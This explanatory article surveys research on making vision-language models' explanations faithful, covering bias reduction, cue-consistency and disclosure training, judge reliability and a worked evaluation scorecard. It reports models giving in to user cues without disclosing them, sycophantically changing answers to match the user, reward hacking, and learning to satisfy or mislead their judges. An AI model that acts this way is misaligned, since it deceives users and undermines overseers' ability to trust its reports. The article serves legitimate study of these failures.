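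Before each pass through the data, the method uses skew to randomly drop some images from over-predicted groups and repeat some from under-predicted ones. It then multiplies each image's loss by e^(−skew). In the example, this gives an image of a female nurse a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an image of a male nurse a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so an error on a male nurse counts four times as much. When an image belongs to several groups, the method uses the skew furthest from zero.

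These are the results on FairFace, a collection of real faces that the researchers did not use for training. For each concept, they took the highest and lowest skew of any group, then averaged over the concepts:

| Model | Training | Highest skew | Lowest skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | None | 0.85 | −1.63 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning on the balanced images | 0.69 | −1.39 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Counter-stereotype training | 0.26 | −0.77 |
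| LLaVA-7B | None | 0.65 | −2.88 |
| LLaVA-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning on the balanced images | 0.49 | −1.02 |
| LLaVA-7B | Counter-stereotype training | 0.40 | −0.86 |

For Qwen-VL, the most over-predicted group fell from about 2.3 times its fair share to 1.3 times, and the most under-predicted group rose from about a fifth of its fair share to a little under half. Most of the improvement came from balanced data for LLaVA and from the extra weighting for Qwen-VL. Across the four models in the study, scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most about half a point.

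This is the best evidence on images that training can make answers more independent, but skew is measured across groups. If gender pushed some women towards "nurse" and an equal number away from it, the skew would be 0 even though gender still affected individual answers. Cheng and colleagues also prompted the models to judge each person "[b]ased on the race, gender, and age of the face", which invites the behaviour that the training is meant to remove. The models replied with only a label, so the study measured neither clean wording nor disclosure.

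Developers can also try to reduce bias without training. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) shifts a model's internal representations towards different social groups while the model generates text.

### Training on reasoning written without the cue

Work on text-only models deals with explanations more directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 to reason in the same way whether or not a cue was present:

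1. Ask a question without a cue and save the model's chain of thought.
2. Add a cue that endorses an option chosen at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the saved chain in response to the question with the cue.

The method needs no correct answers because the training target is the model's own reasoning without the cue. The random choice keeps the model from learning to avoid whatever the user suggests.

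The researchers trained on one cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested on nine. They measured how much more often the model gave a wrong answer when a cue favoured it, or, for the "are you sure?" and option-order tests, how often the model changed its answer. The control is the same model fine-tuned on its own responses to questions without cues. All figures are percentages:

| Cue | Before training | Control | Trained |
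|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The effect fell by 86% for the trained cue and by 37% on average for the others. Changing the order of the options still had almost as much effect as before, perhaps because it adds no text for the model to learn to ignore. If so, the training may also do little to reduce the influence of race and gender in photographs, which add no text either.

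Chua and colleagues mainly measured independence, but they also checked by hand whether responses that followed a cue mentioned it. The model followed the user's suggestion much less often, but among the responses that still followed it, the share that mentioned it fell from 4% to 0%.

Newer text models still have this problem. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used the same kind of test on models from six families and found that they followed cues 4% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and cue.

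### Training a model to disclose an influence

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the opposite approach with Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for questions where a cue changed the model's answer but its explanation left out the cue's influence. For these questions, Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning Llama gave without the cue so that it stated the cue's influence and ended with the cued answer, and they trained Llama on the edited version. When a cue had not changed the answer, they trained Llama on the reasoning it gave without the cue, as in Chua and colleagues' method.

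The researchers compared the two methods before and after a round of reinforcement learning that deliberately rewarded wrong answers endorsed by cues. The results are for cues that neither method had trained on:

| Training | Disclosure before | Silent failures before | Disclosure after | Silent failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% | 11% | 88% |
| Chua and colleagues' method | 4% | 2.5% | 1% | 99% |
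| Disclosure training | 43% | 6% | 94% | 6% |

Disclosure is the share of cue-driven answers whose explanation gives the cue as a reason. Silent failures are cue-driven answers whose explanation does not, measured as a share of all responses. Before reinforcement learning, Chua and colleagues' method left the fewest silent failures because it cut how often the model followed cues from 10% to 2.5%. After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, and only the one with disclosure training usually gave the cue as a reason.

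This is direct evidence that independence and disclosure can conflict. Which is better depends on the training that follows. If the later rewards are sound, removing the influence makes sense. If the labels reflect a stereotype, for example because annotators tended to call women in hospitals nurses, reinforcement learning could restore the influence, and a model trained only for independence would not disclose it. However, the reward in this experiment was an extreme case, because 90% of the training questions rewarded following a cue.

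Disclosure training can also make models report influences that did not exist. Before reinforcement learning, the model did not blame a new cue in 97% of the cases where the cue had not affected its answer. By the end, it mentioned a cue almost every time, and its admissions had become less informative because many no longer included the answer it would otherwise have given.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) builds that information into the reward. A second model reads the first model's response to a question containing a cue and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. In one example, the trained model reasons that eating a husband's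 doughnut was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers that it was fine.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 87% of cue-driven answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The method measures disclosure and does not try to stop the model from following cues. It also barely worked for cues against an option. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the score for these rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues that favour an option. Stereotypes often rule something out, as when a model assumes that a woman is not the surgeon, so this weakness could matter a great deal.

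*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another text-only method, targets the wording of the reasoning. It trains a model to notice a stereotyped step, write something like "Wait", and continue differently. The responses in each preference pair share the text before the stereotyped step, so only the continuation affects the comparison. The main results, however, are benchmark scores for answers. Before this training, Qwen3-8B gave 89 wrong answers in 1,000 ordinary responses, and only 29.2% of the wrong answers contained a step that relied on a stereotype. Correcting visible steps would not help with the other errors, which may have had nothing to do with bias or may have come from bias that left no trace in the text.

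### From text to images

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work testing Chua and colleagues' method or disclosure training on images. The closest studies have different aims. Zhao and colleagues' training with true and false captions, described earlier, rewarded correct answers and did not require the same reasoning with and without the caption. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) trains a model on pairs of logically equivalent questions about one image, with no misleading cue. Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked for disclosure only in the prompt, and this prompting did not reliably reduce errors.

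Chua and colleagues' method would need a change to work for gender, because a developer can delete a user's remark but can't remove gender from a face. If the developer used the explanation for the man as the target for the woman, the model would learn to treat its answers about men as the standard, even when they were wrong. A better target might be the explanation the model writes when the face is covered and the badge is still visible. Disclosure training is easier to adapt, because it only needs pairs of images on which the answer changes. In both cases, the developer would have to correct the pronouns.

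### Testing with matched images

To measure all three aims, a developer needs pairs of images that differ only in the irrelevant feature. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) makes such pairs by editing only the face in real photographs, which keeps the clothes and background the same. A test based on this idea could work as follows:

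1. Choose photographs with clear evidence for the answer, such as a readable badge, and others with none, for which "cannot tell" is the right answer.
2. Edit the face to change the perceived gender. Start from photographs of women for half the pairs and of men for the other half, so that traces of editing are not always on the same side.
3. Make a control copy of each photograph by replacing the face with another of the same gender and similar age.
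4. Have people check that the evidence, expression and apparent age have not changed.
5. Ask the same question about every version, without mentioning gender. Vary the order of the options, and use the same order within each pair.
6. Record whether the answer changes, and in which direction. McNemar's test, described earlier, can show whether the changes favour the stereotype.
7. Have a judge read both explanations in each pair together and mark any appeal to a stereotype and any statement that gender affected the answer. Reading them together exposes double standards such as the one about smiling.

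Suppose a developer tests three versions of a model on 200 pairs:

| Pairs in which | Before training | After training for clean wording | After training for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes with gender | 40 | 38 | 12 |
| The answer changes with the control face | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| An explanation appeals to a stereotype | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| The answer changes with gender and an explanation says so | 24 | 1 | 1 |
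| The answer changes with gender and neither explanation says so | 16 | 37 | 11 |

The model trained for clean wording has almost stopped citing stereotypes, but gender still changes its answers nearly as often as before, and the number of undisclosed changes has more than doubled. Someone who read only the explanations would still prefer this model. The model trained for independence changes its answer with gender only slightly more often than with the control face, so most of its remaining changes are probably ordinary instability.

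The developer should count refusals separately from unbiased answers. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) classed refusals as unbiased, and several older models refused to answer its multiple-choice questions about people's income, education, politics and religion. One of these models, Gemini-1.5-Pro, used "doctor" more often for men than for women when describing the pictures, although the collection had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The test should therefore include open-ended tasks, such as describing the person or drafting a reference, as well as direct questions.

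## Deciding whether the trained explanations can be relied on

After training, a developer usually has at least one explanation score that has risen. It is often the score that the training rewarded, so the rise alone is weak evidence that a reader can rely on the explanations. A sound validation has four parts:

1. Run the starting checkpoint and the trained model on the same questions, with the same prompts and settings, and compare them question by question.
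2. Score the explanations with a judge model that gave no reward during training, and use the same judge for both versions.
3. Include at least one test that the training never optimised.
4. Report accuracy beside every explanation measure, since a model can contradict itself less simply because it notices less.

### Choosing the comparisons and tests

The size of a gain depends on the baseline. In the experiments by Kancheti and colleagues, ordinary GRPO gained 7.4 percentage points of accuracy over the fine-tuned checkpoint it started from. It gained 5.5 points over the original model when that model reasoned step by step, and only 1.0 point over the original model answering directly. A developer should report both the first comparison, which isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, and the last, which shows how much the whole training process improved on the original model's direct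 answers.

In their planted-cue tests, Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without a cue. If training helps a model answer more of the hard questions, those questions are added to its test, and their answers are probably the easiest to overturn. The trained model could then look less resistant to cues even if it hadn't changed on the old questions. Using only questions that both versions answer correctly without a cue avoids this.

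Kancheti and colleagues evaluated their models with a judge that had not given rewards during training. This is good practice, because a model can't gain from mistakes that only the training judge makes. But both judges applied the same criteria, so a model that raises its grounding score by repeating safe claims can do well with either.

Trained explanations should be checked with a test that is independent of the training. A model rewarded for consistency and visual grounding could be tested with planted cues or edited images. A model trained on cues needs to be tested with kinds of cue that its training left out. Another option is to replace the model's reasoning with a fixed sentence. This test should record the probability of the answer as well as accuracy, because when Zhao and colleagues ran it, the open models became less certain of their answers even where their accuracy rose. Any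 test stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between checkpoints.

### How much a score depends on the judge

Ding and colleagues measured how far their counterfactual consistency score, which tests responses after edits to the cited evidence, depends on the models that run the test. They scored Gemini 2.5 Flash four times (95% intervals in brackets):

| Model that extracts the cited features and judges the responses | Edits by Gemini Image | Edits by FLUX.2 Max |
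|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 (0.56–0.67) | 0.60 (0.55–0.65) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 (0.47–0.59) | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) |

Changing the image editor made almost no difference, but changing the extractor and judge lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.53. The intervals overlap, so part of the drop may be chance. The extractor and judge also changed together, and a different extractor may choose different features to edit, so the lower score may not come from stricter judging. Still, the 0.08 drop is more than twice the gap between the two best models on the benchmark. A developer who switched judges between measurements taken before and after training could mistake the resulting change in score for an effect of training.

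Human labels are imperfect too. Rahimiakbar and colleagues had two people mark whether explanations mentioned a cue, and the two agreed on 86.4% of the labels for image cues (a kappa of 0.68) and 91.2% for text cues (0.80). The judge model matched the reconciled labels almost perfectly, but that comparison covered 113 labels, while the two people had both labelled 134. If the missing labels were mostly disputed ones, the comparison overstates the judge's accuracy. Disagreement on this scale could easily explain a fall of three or four points in silent failures, but not a fall of 68.

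People agree even less about the quality of a whole chain of reasoning. *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, had annotators score 198 responses from nine models for "reasoning faithfulness". Agreement between two annotators was 0.44, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the judge and an individual annotator was 0.49. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with annotators as well as their own disagreement allows. The sample deliberately included many borderline responses, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. But when annotators disagree this much, matching them does not make the judge a good basis for accepting or rejecting any particular explanation.

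A judge's average agreement can also hide a kind of error that it usually misses. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), a study of scientific figures, GPT-4o was reasonably good at finding wrong numbers and wrong visual attributes, but it reported missing details too often. It caught only 7% of the invented content that human annotators had marked, and tended to accept plausible fabrications. Invented content is the most important error for a grounding test to catch, so the developer should measure the judge's misses separately for each kind of error.

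Judges are more dependable when the differences between models are large. Three judges in *MagiC* (2025), a benchmark of visual reasoning, agreed on 94.2% of verdicts on average and picked the same two best and two worst models. They disagreed only on the order of the models in the middle, whose scores were less than four points apart. Liu and colleagues rewarded models for cropping the right evidence. They found that GPT-4o and human annotators gave different scores, and sometimes different margins between methods, but chose the same best method.

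The developer can also test the judge in the same way as the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, propose that a judge's verdict should stay the same when only the presentation of the evidence changes, and should change when the outcome does. They built matched cases in a simple simulated world and found judges that were sensitive to presentation and poor at telling paired cases apart. For the photograph of the cardiologist, a judge should accept "Her badge reads 'cardiologist'" in any layout and reject the sentence if "pharmacist" replaces "cardiologist".

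### When a model learns to satisfy its judge

Reinforcement learning makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including errors the judge misses. Suppose 20% of a model's statements about images are false, and the judge catches 80% of them. The measured error rate is 16%. If training shifts the model towards errors that the judge catches only 40% of the time, the measured rate falls to 8%, even though 20% of the statements are still false. Checking the judge before training wouldn't reveal this, so people need to label a fresh sample from the trained model.

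Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this effect in two small text-only models that solved arithmetic problems for a judge without an answer key. In one pairing of model and judge, the judge accepted 57% of the model's answers to held-out problems before training and 91% afterwards, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The judge's acceptance of wrong solutions rose from about 27% before training to 86% late in training. Stronger judges were less affected, but even with the strongest one, acceptance increased while accuracy stayed flat over the whole run. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so for that model the judge was the reason accuracy had not improved.

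A second judge is not a complete safeguard. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that some text models trained against one judge produced responses that also misled other judges.

Held-out tests of behaviour address much of this concern because their results depend less on how convincing the text is. A program can check whether a user's wrong suggestion changed an answer just by comparing two option letters. If the judge's score and the model's resistance to cues both improve, the model has learned more than how to satisfy the judge. If only the judge's score improves, the model may have learned only to satisfy the judge, or it may have improved in ways the cue test doesn't cover. Human labels on the trained model's responses can help show which happened.

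### Readers who cannot see the image

He and colleagues, whose user study appeared at the start, tested two scores that could tell such readers which explanations to trust.

Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's visual details that a second model confirms. GPT-4o turns the details into yes-or-no questions, then answers them from the image. If three out of four answers are yes, the score is 0.75.

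Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out the other answers. The method hides any mention of the options in the explanation, turns each option into a statement, and has another model estimate the probability that the explanation supports it:

Contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the options

In the clock example, the explanation supported "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. Its visual fidelity was 0.50. The product of the two is about 0.29, which would give a reader reason not to rely on the answer.

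The experiment used 100 questions from A-OKVQA and 100 from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind and low-vision people asked about their own photographs. For each collection, 30 participants per condition read the question, the model's answer and its explanation, and said whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. Some also saw one score, both scores, their product, or a random number.

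Showing the product of the two scores worked best. On A-OKVQA, besides the gains described earlier, it reduced the rate at which participants wrongly rejected correct answers by 5.3 points. Either score alone reduced misplaced trust by only about two to four points. The random number did not bring the same benefit, so showing a number was not enough by itself. Relabelling the scores as general "AI confidence" made little difference, which suggests that participants responded to the number itself without thinking much about fidelity or contrast.

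The benefit therefore depends on how well the score tracks correctness. On A-OKVQA, the product averaged 0.30 higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, but on VizWiz the difference was only 0.06. For GPT-4o on VizWiz, the difference was negative, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to an answer key that rejected valid answers. The accuracy figures exclude "unsure" responses. He and colleagues leave extensive testing with blind and low-vision people to future work.

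The study is good evidence that a score can help people decide when to believe a model. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, better decisions aren't evidence that the explanations are faithful. Developers could also train models to raise these scores, as He and colleagues suggest. But a model trained this way might learn to satisfy the verifier, which would make the scores less useful as warnings. The developer would then need a different verifier for the scores that users see, and would have to check again that high scores go with correct answers.

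### Comparing stated reasons with actions

When a model drives a car, its stated reasons can be compared with the path it takes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, from July 2026, begins with a human comparison, on 200 scenes, of a driving model before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often brought the path closer to an expert's even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

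The researchers then trained their own model to describe the scene, justify a move, name a decision such as "yield", and produce a path. They checked five links between these stages. To reward good links during training, they built a small critic model from examples labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the percentages of responses that passed each check on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country that was not in the training data:

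| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for the path only | Rewarded for the path and by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description matches the camera image | 48.0 | 51.7 | 69.2 |
| Justification follows from the description | 68.5 | 72.7 | 86.4 |
| Decision follows from the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| Path carries out the decision | 60.1 | 73.6 | 82.5 |
| Path carries out the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
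| Overall | 27.7 | 43.4 | 61.4 |

Before reinforcement learning, the decision followed from the justification 95% of the time, but the path matched the justification only 43% of the time. A judge that compared only the justification and the decision would have missed most of the inconsistencies. Training with the critic's reward improved consistency at every link, but the average distance from the expert's path was about 4% greater than with the path reward alone.

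Gemini both labelled the critic's training examples and scored the final models, so the evaluation is not fully independent. Gemini agreed with the majority of four annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check, but any consistent mistakes could pass into the critic, then into the model, and be scored as successes. The critic was least accurate on the first two checks. On those checks, another version of the model, which a judge rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning, did better.

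The study also included a test that the training had not optimised for, in which the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, the model rewarded only for its path said it should slow down and then sped up. The critic-trained model got both its reasoning and its path right in 7.6% of scenes (five), compared with about 4.5% (three) for the other models. These are far too few scenes to show that the training generalises. Both figures are also very low, so even the best model's stated reasons would be a poor guide to how it would handle a rare hazard.

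### A worked scorecard

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions about photographs, rewarding correct answers, consistency and visual grounding. A judge that wasn't used to give rewards during training scores the versions from before and after training on the same 500 questions. For the cue test, the developer takes 200 questions that both versions answer correctly and adds a remark from the user endorsing a wrong option.

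| Measure | Rewarded in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Yes | 330 of 500 (66%) | 345 of 500 (69%) |
| Reasoning contradicts the answer | Yes | 60 of 500 (12%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Correct answers that don't contradict their reasoning | Yes | 297 of 500 (59%) | 338 of 500 (68%) |
| Accurate statements about the image | Yes | 74% | 84% |
| Correct answers when a fixed sentence replaces the reasoning | No | 325 of 500 (65%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
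| Answers that follow the misleading remark | No | 80 of 200 (40%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| Silent failures | No | 60 of 200 (30%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| Silent failures in which the reasoning contradicts the answer | No | 24 of 60 | 3 of 66 |

If 55 questions had a contradiction only before training and 5 only after, McNemar's statistic is (55 − 5)²/60 = 41.7. This is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the gain in consistency is statistically significant. The gain in accuracy is less certain. With 45 questions newly right and 30 newly wrong, the statistic is 15²/75 = 3.0, which is below the threshold.

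The model did not get better at resisting the remark. If 22 answers followed it only before training and 26 only after, McNemar's statistic is 4²/48 = 0.33. The 95% interval for the change in the share of answers that follow the remark runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9, so a large improvement is unlikely. Accuracy barely depends on the written reasoning, since replacing it lowers accuracy by about one point in both versions.

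The last row is the most worrying. Before training, a consistency check would have missed 36 of the 60 silent failures. After training, it would miss 63 of 66. The model follows the remark about as often as before, but its reasoning now almost always fits the wrong answer.

These results would justify using the model to help staff catalogue photographs, provided the staff can see each picture, ask neutral questions and check the details the model cites. For these staff, the new explanations are better than the old ones. The results would not justify using the explanations to audit the model for hidden influences, or relying on them when a doctor types in a suspected diagnosis with the scan. They also would not justify giving the explanations to blind users without a separate reliability score, because about one visual statement in six is still false. If users are likely to add their own guesses,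 the developer could have the system put each question to the model twice, with and without the guess, and show both answers when they differ.
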